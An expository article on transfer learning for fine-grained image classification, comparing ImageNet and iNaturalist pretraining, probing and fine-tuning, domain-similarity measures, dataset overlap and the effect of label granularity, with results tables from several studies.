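# Transfer learning from fine-grained pretrained models and what the inherited weights carry into a new task

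## Fine-grained datasets and how pretrained weights are reused

Transfer learning is a machine learning technique in which a model trained on one task serves as the starting point for another. In image recognition, it usually means taking a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, the source dataset, and adapting it to a smaller collection with its own labels, the target dataset. Labels are expensive, especially when only a specialist can supply them, and a large network trained on a few thousand images tends to fit those images too closely and do badly on new ones. Starting from a trained network eases both problems. Often the source and target datasets both have narrow categories. For example, a network trained to distinguish thousands of plant and animal species can be trained further to recognise 200 kinds of bird.

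A network of this kind processes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. ResNet-50, a widely used design with 50 layers, has about 25 million weights. They start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds in labelled images, measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Pretrained weights are the weights' values when training on the source ends.

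A layer's outputs are called its activations, and a single output is a unit. A weighted combination of units is a direction in the layer's activations. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction responds to. Features in early layers tend to be edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers can be as specific as a wheel or a beak.

Engineers divide the network into two parts. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an image into features, and the head is the last layer, which turns features into one score per category. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone of a ResNet-50 ends in a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image, written here as $f(x)$. The head holds 2,048 weights $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each category $k$, and computes the score

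$$z_k = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k.$$

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The head can weight the backbone's features but cannot create new ones.

### What makes a dataset fine-grained

A fine-grained dataset is a labelled collection whose categories are subtypes of one kind of thing, such as bird species or car models. Such datasets are hard because the categories differ little from one another, while the images within a category differ a lot. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues point out in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* that the basset hound and the bloodhound have similar faces but different colours, whereas the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces. A feature that separates one pair therefore doesn't help with the other. Two photographs of the same breed may also show a puppy and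 an adult, or a clipped coat and a long one, and some of the dogs are wearing clothes.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) notes that some pairs of sparrow species look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers, while a single species may appear flying, swimming or half hidden by a branch. Aircraft are rigid, so pose matters less, but the differences between variants can be even smaller. Variants of one Boeing family differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from a single photograph. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) suggests that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Its baseline classifier, which predated the use of deep networks for this task, recognised 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons but 6.1% of Boeing 737-300s.

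Label granularity is how fine or coarse the labels are, and the same photographs can be labeled at different levels. Maji and colleagues' classifier was 48.7% accurate over 100 variants, and the same classifier was 71.3% accurate over 30 manufacturers, when a prediction only had to name the right manufacturer.

### The datasets

Most experiments on fine-grained transfer use a small set of public datasets. The counts below follow the common split into training and held-out images.

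| Dataset | Categories | Training images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2012 challenge version) | 1,000 general categories | 1,281,167 | 50,000 validation |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 5,089 kinds of organism | 579,184 | 95,986 validation, 182,707 test |
| iNaturalist 2021 | 10,000 species | 2,686,843 | 100,000 validation, 500,000 test |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 5,794 |
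| NABirds | 555 bird categories | 23,929 | 24,633 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 breeds | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 6,667 | 3,333 |

The two iNaturalist datasets are the usual fine-grained sources. Their photographs come from a citizen science website where naturalists post what they have seen and other users confirm the identification. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes the earlier release, which has 675,170 training and validation images, the total that later papers often quote. It includes 964 categories of birds, and its largest category has about 435 times as many training images as its smallest. For each species, all of a photographer's pictures are in either the training set or the test set, so that a familiar camera or location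 could not help the network on the test images. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) presents the 2021 release, which includes 1,486 bird species and has at least 152 training images for every species. This release is split by date, and the same photographer may appear in both the training and test sets.

ImageNet is the general alternative, and it was the default source for most of the period. Its thousand categories cover everyday objects, vehicles and animals. Some are fine-grained, and Van Horn and colleagues counted about 60 bird species and 120 dog breeds among them. *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning* (Cui, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes typical ImageNet pictures as iconic web images, with the object in the centre and a simple background, while iNaturalist pictures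 show organisms at many sizes and in natural surroundings.

The remaining datasets are small and mostly serve as targets. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has about 30 training images per species. Its makers collected the images by searching Flickr, and paid online workers to check them and mark 15 body parts and 312 visual attributes. NABirds has 48,562 images of North American birds, with labels from birdwatchers and ornithologists. Its 555 categories cover about 400 species, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, so some categories are narrower than a species. A typical category in Stanford Cars is a model and production year, such as the 2012 Tesla Model S, according to *Learning to Navigate for Fine-grained Classification* (2018). FGVC-Aircraft has a hierarchy of 100 variants, 70 families and 30 manufacturers. Maji and colleagues divided it into equal thirds for training, validation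 and testing, but later users generally train on the first two combined.

Some of these datasets share images, which matters for any claim about transfer. Khosla and colleagues took all the photographs in Stanford Dogs from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may well be tested on pictures it was trained on. The overlap is much smaller for CUB. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that networks pretrained on ImageNet or other Flickr pictures may have trained on CUB's test images. The blog post *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* reports 23 identical pairs, found by comparing file checksums. Even if all 23 are in the test set, they make up only 0.4% of it, although checksums miss resized or recompressed copies. Wrong labels are a larger source of noise. Bird experts who checked CUB and ImageNet for *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*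 (2015) found that at least 4% of the labels were wrong.

### Replacing the head

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) transferred a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist 2017 to CUB. The network came from earlier work on prototype classifiers, which compare new images with stored examples. It has 18 more layers than the standard ResNet-50, but its output has the same shape. Nguyen et al. removed its entire head, which had one row of 2,048 weights for each of the 5,089 iNaturalist categories, or about 10.4 million weights in total.

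Discarding the old head is standard practice, though some of its weights may still be useful. The *Fine-Tuning* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* trains a hot dog detector from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which already has a "hotdog" category, and one of its exercises is to work out how to use that category's row of weights.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues attached a new head with 200 rows, one for each species in CUB. Its 2,048 × 200 = 409,600 weights and 200 constants started as random numbers, while the backbone kept all its weights from the end of training on iNaturalist. The network's features were already informative, but its scores were meaningless because nothing yet connected the features with CUB's species.

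The first of two ways to continue from here is to freeze the backbone. Nguyen and colleagues left all the convolutional layers unchanged and trained only the new head, for 200 passes through CUB's training images. The resulting classifier named the right species for 85.83% of the test images, with only the head's 409,800 parameters trained on CUB's labels. They also tested the backbone without a head. For each test image, they found the 20 training images whose 2,048 features were most similar to its own and took the most common label among them, which was correct for 85.46% of the test images. So photographs of the same CUB species were already close together in the features learned from iNaturalist, before any weights were trained on CUB.

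The alternative is to keep training the backbone along with the head. Dive into Deep Learning recommends a small learning rate for the copied weights and one ten times larger for the new head. The head is trained from scratch, whereas the backbone's weights are already useful and large steps could spoil them. Every weight in the finished network may differ from its source value, although many will have changed only slightly.

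ResNet-50 contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and variance and keep running averages of both for use after training. These averages are copied along with the weights, but they change when images pass through the layer in training mode, not through the error signal. They can therefore change even if the engineer has frozen every weight, so "frozen backbone" can mean either that only the weights are fixed or that the averages are fixed too. In the Dive into Deep Learning code, the Keras version updates the averages on the hot dog images, while the JAX version by default leaves them at their ImageNet values.

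### Probing, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the backbone, $\theta_S$ their values after training on the source, and $W$ the weights of the new head, including its bias terms. Let $L(\theta, W)$ be the loss on the target's training images, usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. The common procedures differ in which of these weights they train and in the values the weights start from.

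Linear probing holds $\theta$ at $\theta_S$ and minimises $L$ over $W$ alone, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Because $L$ is a convex function of $W$, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the random initial values of the new head have little influence on the result. A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of the existing features can separate the target's categories.

Full fine-tuning minimises $L$ over both $\theta$ and $W$, starting from $\theta = \theta_S$. Partial fine-tuning does the same for some layers and freezes the rest. The frozen layers are usually the early ones, on the reasoning that the edges and textures they detect are much the same in any photograph. In papers, "fine-tuning" without a qualifier generally means full fine-tuning.

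Training from scratch also minimises $L$ over both $\theta$ and $W$, but $\theta$ starts from random values. It can use the same architecture, images and loss as full fine-tuning, and in principle either procedure can reach any weights the other can. If they still produce different networks, the cause must be the starting point or something else the experimenter changed along with it, such as the learning rate or the length of training.

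Results from one way of reusing pretrained weights do not necessarily hold for another. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, and they note that an earlier study of how transfer depends on task similarity had used pretrained networks only as fixed feature extractors. In the 2021 iNaturalist paper, Van Horn and colleagues kept the features fixed when they compared ways of learning them without labels, because they wanted to judge the features themselves rather than the weights' value as a starting point for further training. A source could do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other, because fine-tuning can improve features that a linear probe leaves unchanged.

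### Three separate questions about a transfer

Discussions of transfer often confuse three questions that need different evidence. One is whether pretrained weights raise accuracy on the target at all, which requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same data. Van Horn and colleagues made this comparison on iNaturalist 2021, using a ResNet-50 and ImageNet weights. With a reduced training set of 50 images per species, the pretrained network reached 65.4% accuracy and the one trained from scratch reached 61.6%. With the full training set, the scores were 76.0% and 74.6%, so the benefit shrank as the target dataset grew. Most fine-grained target datasets are far smaller than either of these, and for them the similarity between source and target can matter a great deal.

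Pretrained weights may improve accuracy on a new task in two ways. One is feature reuse, in which the new head uses features already in the backbone, such as one for the shape of a beak. The other is that the copied weights have sizes and proportions that suit training, so a network might learn faster or more reliably from them even if none of the source's features were relevant to the target. A gain in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish these effects, so experiments have to alter the weights or the images and measure how much of the gain remains.

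In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) examined the features of a network after fine-tuning. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network with ImageNet weights, on the 70 family labels of FGVC-Aircraft until it reached 92.2% on test images. Sharma then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each meant to be interpretable. Several directions matched recognisable parts of aircraft. One responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of commercial airliners.

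The network may have learned these features from the aircraft dataset, since windows help to separate the families, or from ImageNet, which also has categories for airliners and warplanes. Sharma applied the autoencoder only to the fine-tuned network, so the results don't show which. Sharma also blurred parts of the images and suppressed individual directions to see whether the classifier's scores fell, but this tests only whether the network uses a feature, wherever it came from. Finding out whether the window features were there before fine-tuning on FGVC-Aircraft would require looking for them in the original ImageNet network as well.

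## When a similar source dataset gives better transfer

An engineer who wants to recognise 200 kinds of bird can usually choose among several sets of pretrained weights. ImageNet has more training images than iNaturalist 2017, but far fewer kinds of bird. Cui and colleagues proposed a measure of how similar a source dataset is to a target dataset, so an engineer can compare sources before training a network on any of them.

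### Measuring domain similarity

The measure needs a network that already produces useful features, written here as $g$. Cui and colleagues passed the images of both datasets through $g$ and averaged the features within each category. Every category then has one feature vector, $g(s_i)$ for source category $i$ and $g(t_j)$ for target category $j$. The distance between two categories is the straight-line distance between their vectors:

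$$d_{ij} = \lVert g(s_i) - g(t_j) \rVert.$$

Each category also has a weight equal to its share of the images in its dataset, so the weights in each dataset add up to one.

The Earth Mover's Distance turns these quantities into a single number. It treats the source categories as heaps of earth and the target categories as holes, with the weights as their sizes. Moving an amount $f_{ij}$ from heap $i$ to hole $j$ costs $f_{ij}d_{ij}$. The distance between the datasets is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every heap and fills every hole:

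$$d(S,T)=\min_{f\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij}=w_{s_i},\quad \sum_i f_{ij}=w_{t_j}.$$

Domain similarity is then $e^{-0.01\,d(S,T)}$. It equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

Suppose a source dataset is 70% gulls and 30% trucks, the target is half terns and half sparrows, and the distances between category averages are as follows.

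| | Terns (0.5) | Sparrows (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gulls (0.7) | 10 | 20 |
| Trucks (0.3) | 40 | 45 |

The plan with the lowest average distance moves 0.5 from gulls to terns, 0.2 from gulls to sparrows and 0.3 from trucks to sparrows. That average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 45 = 22.5, which gives a similarity of $e^{-0.225} \approx 0.80$. Trucks are slightly closer to terns than to sparrows, but moving them to terns would move more of the gulls to sparrows and raise the average distance to 24.

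The same formula can pick out the most useful part of a source. Cui and colleagues scored each source category as if it were the whole source, with a weight of 1. All the weight then starts in one category, so the distance is that category's average distance to the target categories, weighted by their sizes. Gulls have a distance of 15 (a similarity of 0.86) and trucks 42.5 (0.65). The method ranks the categories by similarity and keeps the top $k$. With $k = 1$ it keeps the gulls, and the reduced source is closer to the target than the full one.

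This greedy choice is fast, but it doesn't always find the best subset, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a target might have two categories, A and B, with one source category 5 from A and 35 from B, and another 5 from B and 35 from A. Both average 20, so they rank below a pair of source categories that lie 18 from both A and B, even though the first two together would cover the target at a distance of only 5.

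### Results with ImageNet and iNaturalist

Cui and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, from random weights on each of five source datasets, then fine-tuned all its layers on seven targets. Three of the sources were ImageNet, iNaturalist 2017, and a pool of the two with 1.95 million images in 6,089 categories. The other two were subsets selected greedily from that pool. The 832-class subset combines the 200 best categories for each of the seven targets. The 585-class subset is weighted towards birds, with 400 categories chosen for each of CUB and NABirds, 100 for dogs, and 50 each for cars and aircraft, before duplicates were removed. The other two targets are Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower, and Food-101, which has 101 dishes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

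| Source | CUB | NABirds | Flowers-102 | Stanford Dogs | Stanford Cars | Aircraft | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.84 | 82.01 | 96.26 | 84.19 | 91.31 | 85.49 | 88.65 |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 89.26 | 87.91 | 97.64 | 78.46 | 88.31 | 82.61 | 88.80 |
| Both, pooled | 85.84 | 83.98 | 97.07 | 82.36 | 91.38 | 85.21 | 88.45 |
| 832-class subset | 86.37 | 84.79 | 97.65 | 84.69 | 91.42 | 86.28 | 88.78 |
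| 585-class subset | 88.76 | 87.89 | 97.37 | 85.23 | 90.58 | 86.13 | 88.37 |

Pretraining on iNaturalist instead of ImageNet reduced errors on CUB by more than a third, even though iNaturalist has about half as many images. On Stanford Dogs, the same change increased errors by more than a third. This is not negative transfer, which means doing worse than a network trained from scratch, because the comparison here is with ImageNet weights.

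The Dogs result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Stanford Dogs shares its photographs with ImageNet. Cars and aircraft make a fairer comparison. iNaturalist has no vehicle categories, and pretraining on it instead of ImageNet lowered accuracy on both by about three percentage points.

The pooled source contains every iNaturalist training image, but it lost more than half of iNaturalist's advantage on CUB, so more data did not make up for less relevant data. The experiment doesn't show why, but one possibility is that a network of fixed size has to distinguish many more categories, with birds making up a smaller share of its training images. The 585-class subset recovered most of the loss and also gave the best result on Dogs. It did fairly well on everything, though it never beat iNaturalist on birds and did worse than ImageNet on cars. Differences of half a point mean little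 here, because the standard error of a CUB score near 88% is about 0.4 points with 5,794 test images, and the paper reports a single score for each combination.

For six of the seven targets, accuracy tended to be higher when the measured similarity was higher. The exception was Food-101, where the choice of source made little difference. Food-101 has 750 training images per dish, and Cui and colleagues suggest that transfer helps little when the target is this large. Their formula leaves out the number of images in each dataset, so it cannot predict this effect.

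These results are stronger evidence for the general idea of similarity than for the particular formula. There were only five sources, and three of them were mixtures of the other two. The distances also depend on $g$, a ResNet-101 trained on JFT, a very large Google image collection. It was meant to be a generic extractor, but any network's features are more sensitive to some image properties than others. If $g$ responds strongly to woodland backgrounds, two datasets of woodland photographs will be close together whatever animals they show. Averaging also loses information, since the mean vector for a species whose males and females look different may be far from both.

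### When the training method changes the ranking

The formula depends only on the images and their grouping into categories, so it ranks the sources in the same order however the network is trained. Van Horn and colleagues found in 2021 that the order of actual transfer performance can reverse when the training method changes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on different sources, some with labels and others with self-supervised learning, which needs none, and compared them by linear probing on each target. SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different photographs different features.

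| Source and training | CUB | NABirds | Flowers-102 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, labels | 65.0 | 54.2 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| iNaturalist 2021, labels | 86.2 | 79.7 | 92.7 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet, SimCLR | 44.5 | 33.2 | 79.8 | 42.5 |
| iNaturalist 2021, SimCLR | 36.5 | 26.7 | 86.3 | 25.2 |

With labels, the choice of source made a much larger difference than in the 2018 experiments. Pretraining on iNaturalist gained 21 points on CUB and lost 32 on Stanford Cars, compared with a gain of six and a loss of three for Cui and colleagues. The networks and the iNaturalist releases differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the most likely reason for the larger difference is that Cui and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, whereas the backbone here was frozen and couldn't adapt to a poorly matched task.

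For pretraining without labels, ImageNet was the better source for birds, even though iNaturalist 2021 has about 25 times as many bird species. The gap was larger for SwAV, another self-supervised method, which reached 63.1% on CUB after pretraining on ImageNet but 25.6% after pretraining on a version of iNaturalist 2021 with 50 images per species.

Van Horn and colleagues suggest that the size of the birds in the images may explain the result. About half of the birds in ImageNet, CUB and NABirds fill at least 40% of the image, while half of those in iNaturalist 2017 fill less than 7%. A random crop of such a photograph can miss the bird, and the network then learns to match a patch of sky with a patch of branches. The researchers did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, cropping the photographs around the birds before training. The training settings are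 another possible cause, because the ImageNet networks were the official releases of each method, while the iNaturalist networks mostly used default settings developed for ImageNet.

For plants, by contrast, SimCLR features from iNaturalist already beat those from ImageNet on Flowers-102 in 2021, and later work found a much larger gap. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained a newer self-supervised method, SimDINOv2, on the 1.1 million plant photographs in iNaturalist 2021. They compared it with a public SimDINOv2 model trained on ImageNet, which has a similar number of images. They tested both on 25 species from Pl@ntNet, a plant identification project, with one labelled example per species. The larger of their two networks recognised 77.4% of the images after training on iNaturalist plants and 35.6% after training on ImageNet.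 With five examples per species, the scores were 88.2% and 56.5%. The gain was smaller on PlantDoc, a dataset of plant diseases, where accuracy with one example rose from 23.5% to 31.2%.

The two networks also differed in how their training altered the photographs. Moummad and colleagues dropped blurring, conversion to grey and solarisation, which inverts bright tones, because these can destroy the colours and leaf veins that separate species. Instead, they rotated and sheared the images and reduced the number of colour levels. In a preliminary test with a small network, the new alterations raised accuracy over 4,271 species from 9.70% to 10.35%. This gain is small compared with the 42-point gap, which is probably due mostly to the choice of images. However, they did not train an ImageNet model with the new alterations, so the study cannot completely separate the two causes.

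Similarity also depends on what the target labels describe. Van Horn and colleagues built the NeWT benchmark from 164 yes-or-no tasks on wildlife photographs. When the models were pretrained with labels, iNaturalist 2021 features averaged 80.6% and ImageNet features 74.4%. iNaturalist features were much better for telling an animal's age, at about 89% against 79%. But ImageNet features did better, at 81% against 76%, on questions about an animal's surroundings, such as whether a hummingbird is feeding at a flower. All the tasks used wildlife photographs, so a measure of image similarity would have favoured iNaturalist for both kinds of question.

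### Whether each species has to be in the source

If similarity helps species by species, pretraining should improve accuracy more for birds that are common in the source than for birds missing from it. In the 2025 workshop paper *ImageNet Misrepresents Biodiversity, But Does It Matter For Pretraining?*, Iyer, Rolnick and colleagues looked for this effect with ImageNet as the source. Their target was the animal part of the reduced iNaturalist 2021 training set, which has 5,388 species with 50 images each. They trained one ResNet-50 on it from scratch, fine-tuned another from ImageNet weights, and compared the two networks' accuracy on each bird species.

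ImageNet's bird labels contain many errors, so Iyer and colleagues used 2,850 validation images that bird experts had relabelled. Within the same bird families, they compared species that had at least 40 correctly identified images in this set with species that had none. Pretraining helped most species, but the well-represented ones did not gain noticeably more than the others. Mammals as a group also did not gain more than other animals, although 127 ImageNet categories are domestic animals, mostly dogs and cats.

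This rules out a large effect but could easily miss a small one. The evaluation had 50 images per species, so the standard error of a single species' accuracy can reach seven percentage points. ImageNet weights improve accuracy on this dataset by only a few points on average.

The same researchers also pretrained networks on parts of ImageNet. The 398 animal categories were about as useful as all 602 non-animal categories. For any given number of categories, animals did best, so each relevant image helped more. But random selections of categories, about 40% of them animals, did no better than selections with no animals. In Cui and colleagues' pooled source, too, relevant images helped less in a mixture. The full thousand categories still gave the highest accuracy, so general features from unrelated images also help with animals. Because these experiments all used a general source, they don't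 show whether a species has to be present in a fine-grained source such as iNaturalist.

Iyer and colleagues got a different result when the target was ImageNet's own animal categories. Nearly all the benefit of a random selection then came from the animals in it. However, the networks in that experiment had already trained on those same categories, and often on the same photographs.

### Transfer or recall

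iNaturalist's advantage on CUB has the same ambiguity. Many of CUB's 200 species are also in iNaturalist. A network that has learned to compare beaks and wing bars in general can apply this to a new bird, which is transfer in the usual sense. A network that has already learned to recognise a painted bunting only needs a new name for it, which is closer to recall. If the source contains the test photograph itself, the score may partly reflect memory of that one picture. Cui and colleagues don't report how many species or photographs their two datasets shared, so their 6.4-point gain may mix all three.

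In an earlier study, *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification*, Ge, McCool and colleagues (2015) measured the overlap between CUB and a different source, Birdsnap, which has 49,829 photographs of 500 North American bird species. The two datasets share 134 species. The researchers excluded photographs that appeared in both, varied which species the source contained, and transferred the resulting networks to CUB.

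Researchers fine-tuned an early ImageNet-trained convolutional network on Birdsnap. To measure the result, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features using CUB's labels. They also fine-tuned some networks on CUB before training the classifier.

| Bird images added to ImageNet weights | Without fine-tuning on CUB | After fine-tuning on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All 500 Birdsnap species | 70.1% | 70.8% |
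| 366 species, none of them in CUB | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| 366 species, including the 134 in CUB | 69.5% | not reported |

The sources in the last two rows have the same number of species. Training on 366 bird species not in CUB added 9.7 points, and including the CUB species added another 1.8. So about five-sixths of the gain came without any Birdsnap training on the species in the test. After fine-tuning on CUB, the source without the shared species scored only 0.3 points lower, which is within sampling error.

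This is good evidence that features learned on some birds help with others, but it doesn't settle the question for iNaturalist. The network was much weaker than later ones and scored only 70% on photographs already cropped to the bird. Its ImageNet pretraining also included about 60 bird species, some of which may be in CUB. A source with more images of each species may also allow more recall.

To repeat the experiment with iNaturalist, an experimenter would first match its species names to those in CUB, allowing for old names and for species that taxonomists have split or merged, and then remove duplicate photographs, including resized and recompressed copies. The experimenter would then build two sources with equal numbers of bird species and images, one with the CUB species and one with other birds in their place. After training on each, the difference between their CUB scores would measure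 how much it helps to have seen the CUB species. The difference between the scores from the source without CUB species and from ImageNet would measure how much transfers from other birds. Repeating the test with several random choices of replacement species would show how much the results depend on which species were chosen. A stricter version would leave out whole genera, since training on one gull species also helps a network recognize other gulls.

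Searching for duplicates is worthwhile even when two collections seem independent. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested classifiers of British wildlife on photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen science project. Of the 21,640 test images, 1,039 (4.8%) turned out to be exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every camera sequence that contained a copy.

### Specialist sources and large general models

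By 2023 the best published scores on CUB and NABirds had reached about 93%, and the advantage of a specialist source had shrunk. *MetaFormer* (Diao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested the same network with weights pretrained on three datasets. On CUB it scored 89.7% with the usual ImageNet, 91.3% with ImageNet-21k, a larger general dataset of about 14 million images, and 92.3% with iNaturalist 2021. The NABirds scores were 89.4%, 91.6% and 92.7%. On CUB, iNaturalist was 2.6 points ahead of ImageNet, compared with 6.4 in 2018, and only one point ahead of ImageNet-21k.

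Diao and colleagues concluded that there is no need to select the source data if it has enough images and categories. Their bird results only partly support this, because iNaturalist 2021 gave the highest accuracy with about a fifth as many images as ImageNet-21k. The claim fits cars better, since all three sources gave 94.9% or 95.0% on Stanford Cars and pretraining on plants and animals no longer lowered accuracy. For aircraft, the paper's two sets of results for the same network differ by up to two points, which is more than the difference between the two larger sources.

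Another specialist method brought little further gain. Sastry, Khanal and colleagues (2023), in *BirdSAT*, pretrained a network on iNaturalist bird photographs together with satellite images of their locations. After fine-tuning, first on iNaturalist birds and then on each target, it reached 93.23% on CUB and 93.47% on NABirds. HERBS, a competing method that skipped the iNaturalist step, reached 93.1% and 93.0%, so the difference on CUB is about eight photographs.

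Wrong labels make gains at this level hard to interpret. Van Horn and colleagues also tested their features on a version of CUB that bird experts had corrected. Their best iNaturalist network's score rose from 86.4% to 89.1%, so some of the apparent mistakes on the standard version were errors in the dataset.

General models have grown much larger. DINOv2, a self-supervised model, learned from 142 million images. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pretrained models on small tasks with at most ten images per category. On tasks from a dataset of fungus species, DINOv2 reached 74.9%, while no model trained on the standard ImageNet passed 62.9%. On aircraft, DINOv2 reached 70.3% and the best of the ImageNet models 57.7%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, reached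 78.8% on aircraft but only 54.8% on fungi, whose names are rare in ordinary text. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good match. The benchmark included no specialist source such as iNaturalist.

Engineers often take a large general model and train it further on a specialist dataset. Pl@ntCLEF, one of the models that Moummad and colleagues used for comparison, is a DINOv2 network fine-tuned on 1.4 million labelled plant photographs. It beat their larger plant-only network in five of eight tests. Starting from a general model helps less when the specialist dataset is very large. Training on ImageNet before iNaturalist improved Van Horn and colleagues' CUB score by two points when they used 50 iNaturalist images per species, but by only 0.2 points when they used the full iNaturalist dataset.

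The October 2026 study by Fergus compared two versions of DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife. The older version has a DINOv2 backbone, and the later one has DINOv3, a newer general model. Fergus fine-tuned both on the same photographs of 28 British categories, such as red and grey squirrels. On the MammalWeb images, the older version was 88.8% accurate and the newer one 90.6%. The newer version also takes larger images as input, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the backbone. The two did not differ significantly on 1,850 images from contributors whose pictures were not in the training archive.

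Both of those starting points had already had specialist training on wildlife, so the comparison doesn't show how DINOv3 performs against a specialist source. None of the studies above compares DINOv3 with an iNaturalist network on CUB or NABirds either. For birds and plants, the evidence clearly favours a specialist source over the standard ImageNet when training uses labels, but its advantage over the largest general models is still uncertain. A fair test would have to check both sources' training data for overlap with the target dataset, since a collection of hundreds of millions of web images may well include photographs of the same species, or even the test images themselves.

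## What fine-grained labels and species names teach a network

The comparisons so far changed both the photographs and the labels. iNaturalist has different photographs from ImageNet, and its birds are all labeled by species, so either difference could explain its advantage on CUB. To separate the two, researchers keep the photographs fixed and change only the label granularity.

A network trained only to label photographs "bird" or "mammal" can get nearly all of them right by detecting feathers and wings. Once it does, little error remains to drive further learning. Its features may still carry some information about beaks, but training doesn't reward this. If the labels are species names, the network must also distinguish birds that differ only in their beaks, so it keeps making errors until it learns a feature that separates them.

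Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split the loss into two parts that make this explicit. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct species, and $P$ the total it gives to all species in the same broad group. Then

$$-\log p_i = -\log P - \log\frac{p_i}{P}.$$

The term $-\log P$ is the loss for naming the broad group, and the other term is the loss for telling apart the species within it. For example, a network might give all birds together a probability of 0.9 and the correct species 0.3. With natural logarithms, the group part of the loss is 0.105 and the within-group part is 1.099. A network trained on coarse labels has only the 0.105 to reduce, so it has almost finished learning, while one trained on species labels also has the 1.099 to reduce, which is more than 90% of its total loss.

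### Common and rare features

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, proved a version of this argument for simplified images. Each image consists of patches, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers. There are two broad classes, say cats and dogs, each with a common feature, $v_+$ or $v_-$. Each breed $c$ also has its own feature, such as $v_{+,c}$. All the features have the same length and are perpendicular to one another.

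An easy image contains several patches with its class's common feature, several with its breed's feature, and some noise. A hard image has the breed patches but lacks the common feature, and it also contains faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of strong noise. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, give as an example of a hard image a close-up of a cat's fur, which doesn't show the ears that distinguish most cats from dogs.

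The theorems concern a small convolutional network trained only on easy images. With the labels "cat" and "dog", its error on new easy images approaches zero, but its error on hard images stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training. With breed labels, its error approaches zero on both kinds of image. The breed-trained network classifies an image as a cat or a dog according to which breed scores highest.

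A network trained with only the label "cat" learns the feature common to all cats first because it appears most often. If there are $k$ equally common breeds, the common feature appears in every easy cat image, but a given breed's feature appears in only one in $k$. Once the network has learned the common feature, the loss is too small for it to learn the breed features. Breed labels remove this imbalance because, among images of one breed, the breed's feature is as frequent as the common one.

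The proof assumes much of what makes fine labels useful: every breed has a visible feature of its own, the labels contain no errors, and the source and target images come from the same distribution. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training on easy images alone exaggerates the effect, since real collections include some hard images, such as close-ups of fur. The theorems also require target labels coarser than the source labels, so they don't cover transfer from iNaturalist species to CUB species.

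### Relabelling the same images

To test the idea on real photographs, Hong and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k. These networks process an image as a grid of patches. The dataset takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. They made coarser labels by moving each image's label up the tree, then fine-tuned every network on the standard ImageNet.

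| Pretraining labels | Categories | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-21k labels | 21,843 | 82.51% |
| One level up | 5,995 | 81.28% |
| Two levels up | 2,281 | 80.26% |
| Four levels up | 519 | 77.53% |
| Six levels up | 160 | 75.53% |
| Nine levels up | 38 | 72.75% |
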